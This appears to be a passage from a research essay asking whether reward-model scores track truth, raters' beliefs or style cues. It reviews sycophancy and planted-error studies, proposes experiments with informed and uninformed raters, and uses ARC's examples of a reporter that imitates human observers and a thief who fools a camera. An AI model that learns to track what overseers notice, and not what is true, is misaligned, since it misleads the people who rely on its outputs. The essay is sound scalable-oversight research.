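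- *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) explains that, on teleological theories, a system's states can be correct or incorrect if selection during its history gave it a function involving the world.
- *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that language models can broadly satisfy such conditions.
- *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) uses Nicholas Shea's theory, which relaxes the requirement for an evolutionary history.

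Evidence from inside a reward model would not by itself show what its score refers to. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a mapping between a model's internal states and something in the world doesn't show that the model represents that thing. Two models can have similar internal structures but respond to different properties of their input. A probe that seems to detect truth in a reward model's activations could therefore be detecting something that only correlates with truth.

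A representation can also be wrong in the same way every time. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that our experiences of colour might be like this if objects have no colours. She thinks theories that define meaning by tracking have trouble allowing for such errors. A score could likewise be meant to estimate truth and consistently fail on a popular misconception. Poor tracking would make it a bad estimate of truth, but would not by itself show that it estimated something else.

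The disjunction problem has no generally accepted solution, so experiments on reward models can't settle what a score refers to under every theory of meaning. They can test whether the score follows the truth or raters' beliefs when the two differ. This narrower question is more useful for predicting what a policy will learn.

### Four cases

The table shows what each reading predicts when an experimenter makes a true answer false or changes only its style.

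| Change | Truth reading | Rater reading | Cue reading | Closest published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error that both raters and the reward model can detect | Score falls | Score falls | Falls if the error removes a rewarded cue | Liu and colleagues' planted errors, with matched styles |
| Error that only the reward model can detect | Score falls | No change | Changes only if a cue changes | Indirect: Sharma and colleagues' hard misconceptions |
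| Error that neither can detect | No change | No change | Changes only if a cue changes | Partial: Wen and colleagues' reward models without the story |
| Style change that raters ignore | No change | No change | Changes if the style has a weight | Bharadwaj and colleagues' comparison with people |

The tests with planted errors show that reward models can respond to more than polish, but both the truth reading and the rater reading predict this. Liu and colleagues had people verify the errors, so careful raters could detect them. Hurried crowdworkers might have missed many of them, and if so, some of this evidence belongs in the row for errors that only the reward model can detect.

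The same uncertainty affects RewardBench 2, which did not measure how many of the errors in its test answers ordinary raters would catch. The meaning of a good result also depends on who labelled the reward model's training data. High accuracy would be good evidence for the truth reading if those raters could not have detected the errors themselves, but not otherwise.

Sharma and colleagues came closer to showing what the score refers to by testing people and a reward model on the same misconceptions. Both did worst on the hard ones. But the reward model probably also encoded less knowledge about those, so we can't tell whether its scores tracked what people believe or what the model itself represents as true.

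A more revealing finding is that the same reward model chose less sycophantic answers when a request for truthful ones was added. This counts against a simple version of the truth reading, in which the score is the model's best estimate of the truth. It fits the rater reading, but it also fits a cue reading in which agreement has a large weight that a request for truth reduces.

Lang and colleagues' theory gives a reason to expect the rater reading to hold when there is enough data. With unlimited comparisons, the best-fitting score depends only on what the rater saw, even if the model has access to more. With limited data, several scores can fit the labels about equally well, and the theory does not determine which one training will produce. Part of the analysis in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* assumes that a simple linear map can translate a capable model's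 features into human ones. If this holds for reward models, a direct translator might be fairly easy to learn.

Errors that neither the raters nor the reward model can detect don't show whether the score refers to truth or to the raters' judgments. The errors in the QuALITY experiment are only a partial example, because people who had the story sometimes caught them. A clearer example would be a mistaken belief that raters hold and that nearly all the model's training text repeats.

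In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, neither people nor reward models strongly favoured agreeable wording, as both the truth and rater readings predict. Reward models' preferences on jargon and length differed from people's, although people disliked these features rather than ignoring them. The cue reading may therefore be right about some features of style and wrong about others.

The readings can also be partly true at once. As a rough approximation,

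change in score = a × change in truth + b × change in raters' belief + c × change in style

Here a includes only truths that the reward model can detect. Suppose an error that everyone can detect lowers the score by 2 points, and an equally clear error that only the model can detect lowers it by 0.5. If the style stays fixed, a is 0.5 and b is 1.5, so most of the 2-point drop follows raters' beliefs. Errors that everyone can detect would, alone, fit any a and b that add up to 2.

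### Matching informed and uninformed raters

A direct test would be to train matched reward models on labels from raters who differ only in what they know. The raters could compare two answers to a question about a long document. Informed raters would get the document, plenty of time and a note of the relevant passage, while uninformed raters would see only the question and the two answers. Every reward model would start from the same language model and receive the full document.

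The experimenter would then train three reward models:

1. One uses only comparisons on which the two groups agree. Its labels can't favour truth over uninformed belief, so its behaviour elsewhere shows which one the training method tends to find.
2. One uses the informed raters' labels on all the comparisons.
3. One uses the uninformed raters' labels on the same comparisons, including their mistakes.

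The test would use new errors that uninformed raters can't detect but the starting language model can. The experimenter should check both conditions by measuring the raters' accuracy and asking the language model to find the errors. The true and false answers should match in length, tone and confidence. About 200 pairs would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% preference for the true answer from guessing.

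If the reward model trained on agreed cases still prefers true answers, it has generalised beyond what uninformed raters could judge. That would be good evidence against the uninformed-rater version of the rater reading. If it shows no preference, the experimenter could retrain it with a few informed labels to see whether the information was available but unused. The third reward model provides a harder test. If it also prefers true answers, at least some of the mistakes in its labels did not carry over to its scores.

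An experimenter could test the cue reading with kinds of error that were absent from training. For example, a reward model that had learned to penalise wrong dates might respond to mismatched numbers and miss an answer that reverses cause and effect. If the model's advantage disappears on new kinds of error, it probably learned a cue, but the truth reading becomes more plausible if the advantage persists across many kinds.

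Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment came close to this design by comparing feedback from less-informed and better-informed customers. But it measured the assistants' behaviour and the customers' outcomes, not whether each reward model could detect matched errors. It showed that better-informed feedback helps, which both the truth and rater readings predict.

Christiano and colleagues consider a related idea, in which a person operates the vault, tries to fool an observer, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the operator exploits one of the camera's 100 software weaknesses, while the observer checks only three others. A reporter that imitates the observer would give the wrong answer, so training on the operator's labels would penalise it.

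But the operator's labels would not penalise a reporter that imitated a more thorough person who checked all 100. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands. Similarly, a reward model trained by informed raters may have learned to predict what an informed rater would believe. To rule this out, a test would have to include errors that fool the informed raters too, and the experimenter would have to know the truth from another source, such as a computer-checked proof.

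The test must also check that, when the document changes, the score rises for the answer it now supports and falls for the answer it now contradicts. The Alignment Research Center considered rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state, but found that a reporter could pass by using that state as a source of randomness. A reward model whose scores changed whenever the document changed could pass a similar test without tracking the document's content.

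Another of the center's examples suggests how to make the test more sensitive. In it, a thief puts a screen showing the untouched room in front of the camera, a little faster on each attempt. Once the thief is fast enough to do this between two camera frames, the human simulator abruptly changes its answer, although almost nothing about the theft has changed. For a reward model, the experimenter could move the sentence that contradicts an answer deeper into the document, so that raters with three minutes notice it less often. If the model can still find the sentence when asked, but its score penalises the error less as fewer raters detect it, the score is tracking what raters notice.
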